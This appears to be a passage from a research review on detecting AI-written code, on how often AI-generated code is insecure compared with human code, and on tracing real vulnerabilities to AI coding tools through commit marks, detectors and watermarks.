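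Very simple detectors can also do fairly well. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, used a decision tree only two steps deep. Its two inputs were the share of lines that were comments and the share of words in those comments that were verbs, and it scored 0.656. Adding a few simple rules raised the score to 0.674. One rule looked for a programming language's name alone on a line, which appeared in about 5,000 of the training samples and is apparently left over from the formatting that chatbots put around code. Khamitov's best detector, which scored 0.638 on the full test, also relied on comments.

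These results fit the earlier finding that much of a model's recognisable style is in its comments. They also suggest that the contest scores partly reflect how the organisers collected the samples. A stray language name would break most programs, so a developer would normally delete it before proposing a change.

Skurla and colleagues note that the organisers had not released the labels for the full test, so entrants could not calculate separate scores for each domain. It remains unclear how well even the best entries did on new domains, where the AICD Bench detectors performed worst.

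### Code with two authors

Programmers often write code with a model's help, so for the third AICD Bench task, Orel and colleagues added two classes, hybrid and adversarial, to the human and AI classes. Hybrid code is human code that a model has rewritten or completed. Adversarial code comes from models prompted or trained to write like a person. The training data covered all nine languages, and half of the test data came from sources not in the training data.

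The best detector, a neural network called ModernBERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.617. This table shows what it did with each class:

| True class | Labelled AI | Labelled hybrid | Labelled adversarial | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7.4% | 14.6% | 1.3% | 76.7% |
| AI | 78.1% | 13.2% | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Hybrid | 58.1% | 39.1% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial | 18.6% | 1.9% | 72.2% | 7.3% |

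The detector labelled 58.1% of the hybrid code as fully AI-written. Most of the mistakes were on 100,000 programs from the Swallow Code collection, which contains human code that Llama 3.3 had rewritten from start to finish. This rewriting can change the original structure drastically, so calling the result AI-written is not entirely wrong. The SemEval contest had a similar four-way task, in which Skurla and colleagues came fifth of 32 with a score of 0.686. Their system also did worst on hybrid code and confused it mostly with fully machine-written code.

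This confusion is harmless if a reviewer wants to know only whether a model was involved, because the reviewer could treat the AI, hybrid and adversarial labels as one. ModernBERT would then have caught 97.8% of the hybrid code and 97.2% of the AI code, but it would also have flagged 23.3% of the human code. Those rates depend on the code coming from sources the model had trained on. The neural networks generally scored above 0.71 on such code and below 0.25 on code from the new sources.

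The AICD Bench definition of hybrid code doesn't cover the opposite case, in which a model writes the first draft and a person then edits it, so we can infer little about such code from this. It is probably common in pull requests that begin with an AI draft.

### New models

Orel and colleagues tested detectors on new models only in the second task, naming a model's family. The average macro-F1 was 0.149 for models in the training data and 0.046 for new models from the same families. Both scores are very low, partly because there were twelve classes and several detectors gave nearly the same answer every time. Even so, the drop suggests a family's style doesn't carry over well from one model to the next.

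A detector that names the wrong model family can still correctly label the code as model-written, but how often it does depends on which model wrote it. In the same task, ModernBERT labelled 99.6% of human code as human, but it also gave that label to 47.6% of the programs by StarCoder, an open model for code, compared with 14.5% for DeepSeek's models and 0.6% for OpenAI's. StarCoder was trained mostly on open-source code written by people, which may explain why its programs resemble human code.

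CodeMirage, an earlier benchmark with 210,000 samples from ten models, provides some more encouraging evidence. It included tests of human-or-model detection on models outside the training data, and detectors such as CodeT5+ had F1 scores above 0.80. Orel and colleagues think this may mean the benchmark is too easy. The scores still suggest that a new model is a smaller obstacle than a new domain, at least while the rest of the code stays similar.

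In an October 2026 study, Djire argues that detectors have a "half-life", meaning that they stop being useful as models change. The study tested detectors on 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one from each of seven code generators. GPTSniffer and DetectCodeGPT, a likelihood method for code, labelled almost everything as AI-written, so both were right exactly half the time and had an F1 of zero for human code. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 52% to 58% of the time.

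These striking failures are poor evidence of decay. The seven generators, which include ChatGPT, Code Llama and Amazon's CodeWhisperer, date from about 2023, so they are about as old as the detectors. GPTSniffer failed even on ChatGPT, the model it was built to recognise. The mistakes were on the human programs, which don't change as AI improves. All seven comparisons used the same 18 human programs, so the seven zeros are one result counted seven times. The study shows that the two detectors transferred badly to a small new set of programs. Showing decay would require testing one detector on several generations of models, with many more human programs.

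Djire also asked eight general-purpose models to judge the same programs. Asked a plain question, GPT-5-mini was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on the generator, far better than the dedicated detectors. Gemini 3 Flash was right only 8% of the time on CodeWhisperer's programs. Prompts that described what to look for helped some models but hurt GPT-5-mini. Each comparison used only 36 programs, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the spread is wide enough to show that one model's good result is a poor guide to how well another will do.

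None of these tests covers the models that programmers use most today, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The 77 models in AICD Bench include no Claude model, no OpenAI model later than GPT-4o and no Gemini model later than 2.5. SemEval's task on naming the model family covered ten families, but not Claude or Gemini.

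## How often AI-written code is insecure: from Copilot in 2021 to the tests of 2026

Knowing that a model wrote a change would help a reviewer find flaws only if models make more mistakes than people do, or different ones. Most published figures don't compare models with people. They come from tests in which every task has both a safe and an unsafe solution, and models have produced the unsafe one roughly 40% to 45% of the time since 2021. That is a real weakness, but the rate is a poor estimate of how much ordinary AI-written code is flawed.

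### The Copilot study of 2021

In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. That summer, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested how secure its suggestions were using 89 scenarios, each a short, unfinished program for Copilot to complete. None contained a flaw at the start, but the simplest way to finish the program could introduce one.

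Many scenarios asked for a database query that used somebody's input. A programmer can write such a query in two ways, shown here in simplified form:

```
query("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + user_id)
query("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", user_id)
```

The first line pastes the input into the database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of an ID can read or delete other people's records, an attack known as SQL injection. The second line sends the input separately, so the database treats it only as data. Both lines give the same result when a visitor types an ordinary ID, so an ordinary test of whether the program works would not reveal the flaw.

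Pearce and colleagues requested up to 25 completions for each scenario and discarded those that would not compile, which left 1,689 programs. They checked these with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, where possible and by hand otherwise. They looked only for the one flaw each scenario was about, counted it only if it was definitely there, and did not test whether the programs worked. By this standard, 40.7% of the programs were vulnerable, as were 39.3% of Copilot's top suggestions, which a hurried programmer is most likely to accept.

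The main part of the study covered 18 of the 25 weakness types that MITRE ranked as most dangerous that year. In this part, 44% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable (50% in C and 38% in Python). The rate depended heavily on the type of flaw. 58 of 66 programs used a block of memory without checking that the system had provided it, but only 12 of 63 had a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker's text run as code in another visitor's browser.

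Missing authorization, the flaw in the message-board example, was one of the seven types the researchers left out. They considered it a mistake in a program's overall design, which a test of short fragments would not capture.

### Five years of similar scores

Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, runs a narrower test on far more models. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) covers more than 150 models to date. The test has 80 tasks, five for each pairing of four programming languages with four types of flaw. Each task is a single function with a piece missing and a comment describing what the piece should do. The prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the completed function for the task's type of flaw.

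Overall, 55% of the completions were secure, but the average hides a sharp split between flaw types:

| Flaw type | What goes wrong | Secure completions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program uses a method that attackers can break | 86% |
| SQL injection | Input becomes part of a database command | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting | Input becomes part of a web page and can run as code | 15% |
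| Log injection | Input can forge entries in the program's log | 13% |

By language, the rates were 62% for Python, 58% for C#, 57% for JavaScript and 29% for Java. Veracode suspects that models learned insecure patterns from the large amount of old Java code online. The figures don't quite match, since the four flaw types average 49% and the four languages about 52%. The breakdowns may cover a different set of models from the headline figure.

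Models score low on cross-site scripting and log injection because preventing these flaws requires knowing which data came from a user, and the tasks show the model only one function. Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) acknowledges that the models "have no way of determining this information". By contrast, using a safe database query or a strong encryption method is right whatever the rest of the program does. Cross-site scripting and log injection account for about five in six of the failures in the table, so the headline rate largely reflects what models do when they can't see where the data came from. The failures are still informative, since a cautious programmer might clean the data anyway. But the spring update treats them as evidence that models can't follow data through a large program, which a test with one function at a time cannot show.

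Since 2023, the share of completions that are secure has stayed between 45% and 55%, while the share with valid syntax has risen from about 50% to 95%. The main exceptions are OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October 2025, GPT-5 Mini scored 72% for security and GPT-5 scored 70%, but GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason first, scored 52%.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, gives an average score of 56%. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 at 62% (Underhill, 2026, *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*). Six of the eleven models on the leaderboard scored between 50% and 53%. The best score was four points below GPT-5 Mini's from the year before, a difference of only about three of the 80 tasks.

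Veracode has a commercial interest in these results, and its press release for the July report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), recommends the company's own products as a remedy. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the company explains its method in detail. But it chose flaw types that it believes its scanner detects accurately, and it relied on the scanner instead of reviewing the results by hand. Another scanner might give different results for some of the same code. The test also doesn't check that the completed function works, so a model could pass by leaving out the query altogether, although Veracode found this to be extremely rare in a small sample.

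A broader test by the security consultancy IOActive produced a similar average. In *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, Flood (2026) gave 730 everyday programming requests in 27 languages to 23 models and four set-ups of coding applications. No request mentioned security. Automated detectors gave each program two points if secure, one if partly protected and none if it had an exploitable flaw with no meaningful protection. The scores in the report's ranking average 59.8% of the possible points, though other parts give 58.1% and 58.9%. About a third of the programs got no points.

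Oddly, StarCoder2, a small open model, scored 62.8%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 59.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6. Flood concludes that a model's size and reasoning ability have little to do with the security of its code. The weaker models may instead have scored well because they write simpler programs, which give the detectors less to flag. Some of the detectors' checks are also debatable. For example, 98.8% of programs failed the check for rate limiting, a cap on how many requests a user can make, but many real systems enforce that cap outside the program.

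Flood's results for coding applications are more useful. GPT-5.4 scored 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex app, 19 points more than on its own, and 83.8% when the app also had security instructions. Claude Code scored 63.4%, while the Claude model it was running scored 55.9% on its own. Veracode tests only models on their own, so its flat trend may not reflect improvements in the tools developers use.

Flood also ran the same prompts five times on each of 20 models. In 13.8% of the tests, a model wrote fully secure code in one run and fully vulnerable code in another. In these cases, a reviewer could not tell from the model and prompt alone whether the code was safe.

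### Human and model code under the same scanner

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared code written by people and by AI for the same tasks, which none of the tests above did. The researchers took 787,562 functions that people had written for open-source projects, each with a short description. Models from three families then wrote their own versions from the description and the function's signature (its name and inputs). The researchers ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on both the human and AI versions. They had not picked the functions for their security risks, so the rates of insecure code are much lower than in the other tests.

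| Functions with a security finding | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In Python and Java, every model had a higher rate than the human programmers, though in Python Qwen's was only slightly higher. In Java, the models had between 1.6 and 10.9 times as many high-severity findings as the humans. In C, the overall rates were similar, but the human code had more high-severity findings (13,565) than any of the models (5,941 to 11,491). *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), an earlier version of the study limited to Python and Java, had concluded that AI-generated code has more high-severity vulnerabilities, but the C results show that this isn't true in general.

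The comparison is not entirely even, because the models' functions were typically about half as long as the human ones. The gap per line of code in Python and Java would therefore be wider than in the table. Qwen's rate in C is low partly because 16% of its C functions were empty or too broken for a scanner to read. The human functions, however, came from existing projects, where other programmers may already have corrected them, while the models had one attempt and couldn't see the rest of the program. Semgrep's findings are also only possible weaknesses, and nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit them.

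The models are also old. The OpenAI column is GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, and a small open model, gpt-oss-20B, for C. Improta and colleagues therefore tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 of the same kind of task:

| Functions with a security finding | Human | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% |

Only the gap in Python was clearly larger than chance would explain. Claude's code was about as good as the human code on ordinary defects, such as unused variables. The selection of tasks probably put Claude at a disadvantage. The 600 tasks came from a benchmark of difficult tasks on which at least two of the older models had each produced several findings, with at least one type in common. The human version didn't need to have any findings. If newer models tend to do badly on the same tasks as older ones,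 the gap would be smaller on ordinary tasks.

### Why the test rates don't apply to ordinary code

This benchmark also shows how much the choice of tasks affects a flaw rate. The scanner flagged 5.6% of the human-written Python functions in the full collection but 15.5% of those for the selected tasks. The rate rose from 3.0% to 12.5% in Java and from 8.9% to 40.0% in C. The collection and the scanner were the same, so the difference comes from which tasks the researchers kept.

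For a single type of flaw, the rate in ordinary code is roughly

$$r = q \times f$$

where $q$ is the share of functions in which the flaw could occur at all and $f$ is how often the author makes the mistake in those functions. Pearce and colleagues and Veracode set $q$ to 1 by design, because a function that never touches a database can't reveal anything about SQL injection. Their results are estimates of $f$. Suppose that one function in 20 offers an opportunity for a flaw, and that a model takes the unsafe option 45% of the time. Then $r$ is 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2%.

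A low flaw rate per function doesn't make a whole program safe. If a program has 100 functions, each with a 2.3% chance of being flawed, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 90%. To interpret a flaw rate, readers therefore need to know whether it refers to functions, files or whole programs.

The value of $f$ also depends on the surrounding code. In one of the Copilot scenarios, 6 of 25 completions were open to SQL injection. When Pearce and colleagues added a safely written database function, none of 18 completions was vulnerable, and when they added an unsafe one, 17 of 18 were. Even rewording a comment without changing its meaning affected the rate. A model may therefore write much safer code in a well-kept repository than on an isolated task, and less safe code in a carelessly written one.

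Researchers can avoid artificial tasks by collecting AI-written code that developers have published. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), by Fu and colleagues, took this approach and checked the snippets for as many types of weakness as possible, not just one per task. According to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), 24.5% of the JavaScript snippets had security issues. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises a larger study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. That study found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the files, and Python was the worst language.

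Both figures are well below 40%, but the studies differ in too many ways to use the gap to measure how much the prompted tests exaggerate. Developers may also have fixed or discarded the worst suggestions before publishing, and neither study compares the code with a human version of the same code. Counting vulnerabilities found in released software would be a closer measure of actual harm, but someone would have to work out which ones a model wrote.

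### Familiar flaws in different proportions

On the present evidence, AI-written programs mostly have the same kinds of flaws as human ones. Some kinds are much more common and others less so, depending on the language and the model. Improta and colleagues' counts show this for some of the most frequent types:

| Findings | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: input can become a system command | 2,200 | 13,400 | 10,900 | 7,300 |
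| Python: unusual conditions handled badly | 13,200 | 1,500 | 500 | 8,200 |
| Java: sensitive data written to a log | 3,700 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 9,300 |
| Java: debugging code left in | 1,900 | 5,700 | 17,500 | 4,700 |
| C: data can overflow its allotted memory | 29,200 | 22,500 | 16,800 | 14,200 |
| C: race condition | 3,100 | 5,200 | 6,600 | 3,700 |

These are differences of degree. Semgrep found 45 types of weakness in the human Python code and between 43 and 45 in each model's, and the numbers were also close in C. Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have kept some of the older models' tendencies. On the 600 harder tasks, its Python code had 26 system-command findings, compared with 8 in the human code, and its C code had 18 race conditions, compared with 9. A race condition occurs when something changes between a program's check and the action that depends on it.

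The models differ from each other as much as they differ from human programmers. DeepSeek's Java functions had a finding more than three times as often as Qwen's, and most of DeepSeek's Java findings were leaked log data or leftover debugging code. Knowing which model wrote a piece of Java code therefore tells a reviewer much more than knowing only that a model wrote it.

New kinds of mistake by models are harder to rule out. Semgrep, CodeQL and the detectors from Veracode and IOActive all search for known patterns, and Pearce and colleagues' manual checks used MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, so none of these counts would include an uncatalogued flaw. Static analysis is also weak at finding missing checks, so a model could leave out authorization far more often than people do without changing the figures much.

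One of the ordinary defects, an input that a function declares but never uses, may be relevant here. It was common in code from all three model families. In C, it accounted for 12% to 32% of the defects in the models' code, compared with 8% in the human code. Most unused inputs are harmless, but on the message board, a function that received the member's identity and never used it would let anyone read anyone else's messages.

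## Tracing real vulnerabilities back to AI tools

The two main ways to work out which known vulnerabilities a model wrote are to look for a record of it and to guess from the code. Researchers at Georgia Tech look for marks that AI tools left in a project's change history. By late March 2026 they had linked 78 vulnerabilities to such tools, which is almost certainly an undercount. A team at the University of Leicester ran an origin detector over files with known bugs. It flagged 10.79% of the files from one source and 5.56% from another as AI-written, but most of those could be false alarms.

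### From an advisory to a signature

"Vibe coding" means having a model write a program without reading the result closely. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced, whether or not anyone read the code. The method page of Vibe Security Radar describes a process with five main steps:

1. The researchers collect advisories, the public notices that announce a vulnerability, from sources such as the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).
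2. For each advisory, they look for the commit that fixed the flaw.
3. They trace the flawed code back to the commit that introduced it, using `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file.
4. They check that earlier commit for the marks of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or the email address of a bot account.
5. A language model studies the fix and the earlier commit, and judges whether the AI-written change really caused the flaw.

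Suppose a fix replaces an unsafe database query with a safe one. `git blame` traces the unsafe line to a commit from last June whose message lists Claude Code as co-author. The model in the fifth step has to determine whether Claude Code wrote the unsafe query or only re-indented an existing line.

Tracing is harder when the flaw is a missing check. For the message board, the fix would add a comparison that was never there, so there is no faulty line to trace and the search has to start from the surrounding code. Tracing then depends more on the last step. In its notes on the software, Georgia Tech SSLab describes a first screening with a precision of about 80%, followed by a longer investigation in which an AI agent searches the project's history.

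The list includes flaws of this kind, which the laboratory tests mostly left out. One is in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can message through chat services. It was supposed to obey only approved senders, but it accepted anyone whose fixed ID or display name matched an approved entry, and senders can change their display names.

### What the count includes

By 20 March 2026, the total was 74. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, a news item from April, rates 14 of these as critical and 25 as high-risk. About 18 came from 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026. The project's dashboard gives a total of 78 for advisories from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026.

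The researchers had scanned 46,831 advisories by then, but only 24% of them, about 11,200, came with a fix they could trace. The 78 cases are 0.7% of those, but this figure doesn't measure AI's share of known vulnerabilities. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, calls the total a lower bound and not a ratio, because the researchers can't tell whether AI had a part in the remaining cases. Many of the advisories probably also concern code older than the tools.

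In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times the confirmed count, or roughly 400 to 700 cases across open-source software. The estimate draws on projects like OpenClaw, which relied heavily on AI-written code and had more than 300 advisories. The researchers could confirm only about 20 cases there because most of the project's history has no AI marks. If AI wrote all 300 flaws, the true number for this project would be about 15 times the confirmed one. The gap could be much smaller in a project that used AI less. Zhao doesn't describe a systematic sample, so the range is best treated as an informed guess.

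OpenClaw accounts for about 20 of the 74 cases, more than a quarter, which makes the rise in early 2026 hard to interpret. Some of that rise may reflect the attention OpenClaw received. Developers were also using AI tools more, and more AI-written code would produce more flaws even if its quality stayed the same.

The count also depends on how hard people search for flaws. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published around 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 and around 2,500 in July. The July figure is about five times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The tracker's coverage ends before this surge, and a new count could rise steeply just because people had found more old flaws.

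### Tools that sign their work look worse

Claude Code appears most often on the list, mainly because it "always leaves a signature", according to Zhao. Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, measured how uneven these traces are. They searched the histories of more than 180 million repositories for AI marks in commits, then compared the results with a separate collection of pull requests by AI agents:

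| Tool | Commits with its mark | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | 1,127,201 | 50,447 |
| Claude Code | 850,157 | 5,137 |
| Devin | 215,998 | 29,744 |
| OpenAI Codex | 843 | 814,522 |
| Cursor | 0 | 32,941 |

The commits run to autumn 2025 and the pull requests only to July, so the columns are not exactly comparable, but a few months can't explain differences this large. Codex and Cursor usually work through pull requests that teams "squash" into a single commit when merging, and that commit often lacks the agent's name. Claude Code more often commits directly, under its own signature. The Georgia Tech researchers use GitHub's records to look inside squashed commits, which should recover some of the missing names, but not those of tools that never left one.

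If two tools each introduce 100 published vulnerabilities, but one signs 90% of its commits and the other signs 1%, a count based on signatures would attribute about 90 vulnerabilities to the first tool and one to the second. Ranking tools by such counts would therefore penalize companies that label their tools' work.

The choice of mark also affects the count for a single tool. When Khosravani and Mockus looked only for Claude Code's bot account, they found 28,154 commits, or 3.3% of the number they found by also searching commit messages. Both the census and the vulnerability tracker avoid this undercount by using several kinds of mark.

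Khosravani and Mockus also examined whether signed AI commits lead to more bugs. For each bug that a human later fixed, they looked up the previous commit to the same file. If an AI tool caused more than its share of bugs, that earlier commit should be the tool's more often than its share of the project's commits would predict. The earlier commit was Claude Code's only a third as often as predicted. For the agents OpenHands and Aider, the figures were about 0.4 and 0.6 times as often. These are bugs of every kind, though, and few of them are likely to be vulnerabilities. Between 15% and 46% of the later commits were missing from the data, so the previous commit on record was often not the real one. Khosravani and Mockus call this the weakest of their evidence on quality.

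### Guessing the origin of known bugs

The Georgia Tech researchers plan to recognise AI-written code from the code itself, so they can examine cases without a signature. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) have already tried this on known bugs in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, and their results show what can go wrong.

They used DetectCodeGPT, the likelihood method that labelled nearly everything as AI-written in Djire's small test. It makes altered copies of a program by inserting spaces and line breaks at random, then uses a language model to measure how much less probable the copies are than the original. Models space their code very regularly, so the drop in probability should be larger for a model-written program. If the drop exceeds a threshold, the method labels the program as AI-written.

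Ji and colleagues used bugs from PreciseBugs, a collection published in 2023, selecting those drawn from the NVD and from OSS-Fuzz, a service that finds crashes by feeding programs unusual input. They kept only bugs from after October 2021 and excluded bugs in C and C++ code, which the detector can't handle. For each remaining bug, they ran the detector on the whole file that contained it.

It labelled 10.79% of the NVD cases and 5.56% of the OSS-Fuzz cases as probably AI-written. All of the flagged OSS-Fuzz cases were uncaught exceptions, which are errors that a program fails to handle. In the NVD data, faulty authentication had the highest rate of any flaw type, at 12.57%.

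Even if the detector were perfect, these figures would describe the period from late 2021 to 2023, before most of today's coding agents existed. They would also not show that AI wrote the bugs, because a person could have written the bad line in a file of mostly AI-written code.

The detector also mistakes human code for AI code. Ji and colleagues ran it on eight well-known open-source projects as they stood in October 2021, four months after the first preview of Copilot, when almost all of their code must have been written by humans. It flagged 82% of the code in Google's Go-github, 57% in Guava, 41% in Kafka and 11% in Act. By 2025 its rates had fallen to 70%, 38% and 26% in the first three, although developers' use of AI had grown greatly. The detector seems to be responding to something other than AI authorship in these projects. Ji and colleagues suspect repetitive code, such as tests,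 and warn against treating the early rates as evidence of AI use.

A little algebra shows how far such errors could move the results. Let $s$ be the true share of AI-written files, $t$ the detector's true positive rate and $f$ its false positive rate. The share it flags is then

$$p = ts + f(1-s), \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

Nobody knows $t$ or $f$ for these files. With $p$ at 10.79%, as in the NVD data, a few plausible values give very different answers:

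| False positive rate | True AI share if the detector catches 70% | True AI share if it catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 36% |
| 5% | 9% | 23% |
| 10% | 1% | 4% |

A false positive rate of 5.56% would be enough to explain every flagged file behind the OSS-Fuzz figure. The detector's false positive rate on Act's 2021 code was about twice that.

The results depend just as much on the detector's threshold. When Ji and colleagues lowered it by 20%, the detector flagged more than 90% of the code in all eight projects. They describe their findings as proxies and advise readers to look at changes over time instead of absolute levels, but the two bug figures are absolute levels. Running the same detector on bugs from before 2021 would have given a baseline for those figures, and testing bug-free files from the same projects would have shown whether it flags buggy files at a different rate.

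A second study has the same problem on a larger scale. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined five detectors and applied them to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. They concluded that humans had introduced over 75% of the vulnerabilities, which leaves up to a quarter for AI. In their own test, on equal numbers of human and AI files, the combined detector found 72.2% of the AI files, and 71.6% of the files it flagged were AI-written. This means it also flagged about 29% of the human files, so it could attribute a quarter of the vulnerabilities to AI even if humans had written all the code.

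The study's timeline also suggests false alarms. The share of vulnerabilities attributed to AI peaked at about 25% at the beginning of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Wang and colleagues attribute the peak to early enthusiasm for Copilot, but that seems less likely. They acknowledge that their main findings depend on the detector's accuracy, and leave measuring the effect of its errors to future work.

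### Marks added on purpose

Investigators would have less need to infer whether AI wrote a piece of code if AI tools consistently recorded what they had written. The Georgia Tech researchers look for such records, and some editors can now add them automatically. According to Penligent, a security company, the February 2026 version of the code editor VS Code introduced a setting that names the AI tool as a co-author when a commit includes AI-generated code.

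Such records are much more accurate than guesses from style. Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand and found that all 184 commits they had identified by a bot account were genuine. Signatures in commit messages were genuine in 90.5% of the newer sample. Matching on author names was less reliable, partly because some programmers are named Claude.

Even a genuine record of AI involvement usually applies to a whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines the tool wrote. In 7 of 146 correctly identified commits, a person had written the change and credited the AI as co-author. Anyone can type a co-author line, and it doesn't show whether the code is safe or what its author intended.

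A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's provider builds into the output itself. In a well-known scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which Ji and colleagues summarise, the model divides its vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before writing each new token. The division depends on the tokens just before it. The model then leans slightly towards green. A reader notices nothing, but someone who knows the rule can repeat the division and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, the count $G$ in a text of $T$ tokens can be compared with chance:

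$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

In unmarked text of 200 tokens, about 100 should be green. If 140 are green, $z$ is 5.7, and the probability of that by chance is less than one in ten million.

Code is harder to watermark than prose because the rules of the language dictate many of the tokens, which is also why likelihood detectors do worse on code. Suppose only 20 of the 200 tokens were free choices and the model made all of them green. About half of the other 180 would be green too, for a total of about 110. Then $z$ is only 1.4, which is common in unmarked code. A watermark may therefore be detectable in a large file but not in a change of a few lines.

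A clear watermark is good evidence that a particular provider's model produced the text, and unlike a co-author line, it is part of the code. But it works only if the provider takes part, and Wang and colleagues point out that it can't cover code that already exists. Ji and colleagues cite a finding that watermarking can make a model's prose less coherent.

A missing record or watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the code. If a model wrote 50 of a project's last 100 changes and 20 of those carry a record, a reviewer who assumed the 80 unmarked changes were human work would be wrong about 30 of them, or 37.5%. The error would shrink if more tools marked their changes. Khosravani and Mockus call for a standard AI line in commits, like the "Signed-off-by" line that programmers already use to certify that they have the right to contribute their code.

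## Using coding style to predict vulnerabilities: the VulStyle model

Knowing who or what wrote a program helps only indirectly to find its flaws. A classifier could instead learn which coding styles go with vulnerabilities. *VulStyle* (Biringa, Abbas and colleagues, April 2026) tests this approach with a model for C and C++ code. The model scored above 90 out of 100 on two standard datasets but only 31 on a third. Much of that difference probably comes from the datasets. Most of the "style" that the model measures is closer to program structure.

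### Do risky habits recur?

The hypothesis is that risky coding habits are associated with vulnerabilities, especially in languages like C, where programmers manage memory by hand. Help Net Security's *Can your coding style predict whether your code is vulnerable?* gives the example of a developer who handles a buffer (a block of memory that holds data) inconsistently in one function and may do the same elsewhere. If such carelessness also shows in mixed naming conventions or unusual nesting, a classifier could learn to recognise it.

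Some evidence links security flaws to who wrote the code. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) summarises two older studies, one of 124 flawed commits to the Apache web server and one of 413 in ten projects. Both found that less experienced contributors were more likely to introduce security defects. But a project's history already shows how experienced a contributor is, so nobody needs to infer it from style.

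The same types of flaw also recur within projects. According to *X.js* (2026), a study of JavaScript packages, almost half of the advisories published in 2026 concerned a type of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package. The share was at most 10% in any year up to 2024. Programmers' habits could explain this, but the study counted repeats by package, not by programmer, and people who audit a package often find several related flaws at once.

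VulStyle can't show whether developers' habits recur, because it classifies one function at a time with no information about who wrote it. Testing this would take several functions by each developer, to see whether a flaw in one predicts flaws in the others. Biringa and colleagues tested the weaker claim that vulnerable functions have recognisable traits, whoever wrote them.

### How the model works

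VulStyle is a neural network with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The first of its two training stages, pre-training, used 4.9 million functions in seven programming languages, with no labels marking which were vulnerable. The researchers picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict them from the rest. A network that can fill in the gap in `total = price + ___` has learned something about how programs are usually written.

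For C and C++ functions, the network also received the inner nodes of the syntax tree, such as assignments and calls. Leaving out the leaves, which already appear in the function's text, keeps the input short.

The second stage, fine-tuning, used functions labelled as vulnerable or not, from five existing datasets. Here each function came with a list of style features, which fall into four groups:

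| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Statements | `if`, `while`, `return`, `try` |
| Expressions | one-line conditionals, unnamed functions |
| Types | pointers (memory addresses), fixed-size arrays |
| Declarations | variables, methods, classes |

Some of these can reflect a personal habit. The following two lines both cap `n` at a maximum:

```
if (n > max) n = max;
n = (n > max) ? max : n;
```

The first contains an `if` statement and the second a one-line conditional, and a programmer may always prefer one of them. A pointer, by contrast, often shows only that a function works directly with memory, where memory flaws occur. A classifier can learn that connection without learning anything about the author. The listed features don't measure names, comments or spacing, and some, such as package declarations, exist in Java but not in C or C++.

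The style features are also selected from the same kind of tree nodes used to pre-train the network, so the "style" and "structure" inputs overlap. Biringa and colleagues describe one success in which stylometry revealed mixed naming patterns in a buffer-handling function that two other models had missed. The list of style features has none for names, so that clue probably came from the program text.

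### Scores on five datasets

This table shows the F1 score for the "vulnerable" class, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows the score a detector would get by flagging every function.

| Dataset | Vulnerable share of the test | VulStyle | Best other model | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 3% | 95.1 | 91.0 | 6.0 |
| VulDeePecker | 6% | 93.6 | 93.4 | 11.5 |
| Devign | 46% | 62.3 | 58.2 | 63.0 |
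| REVEAL | 10% | 45.3 | 45.3 | 18.7 |
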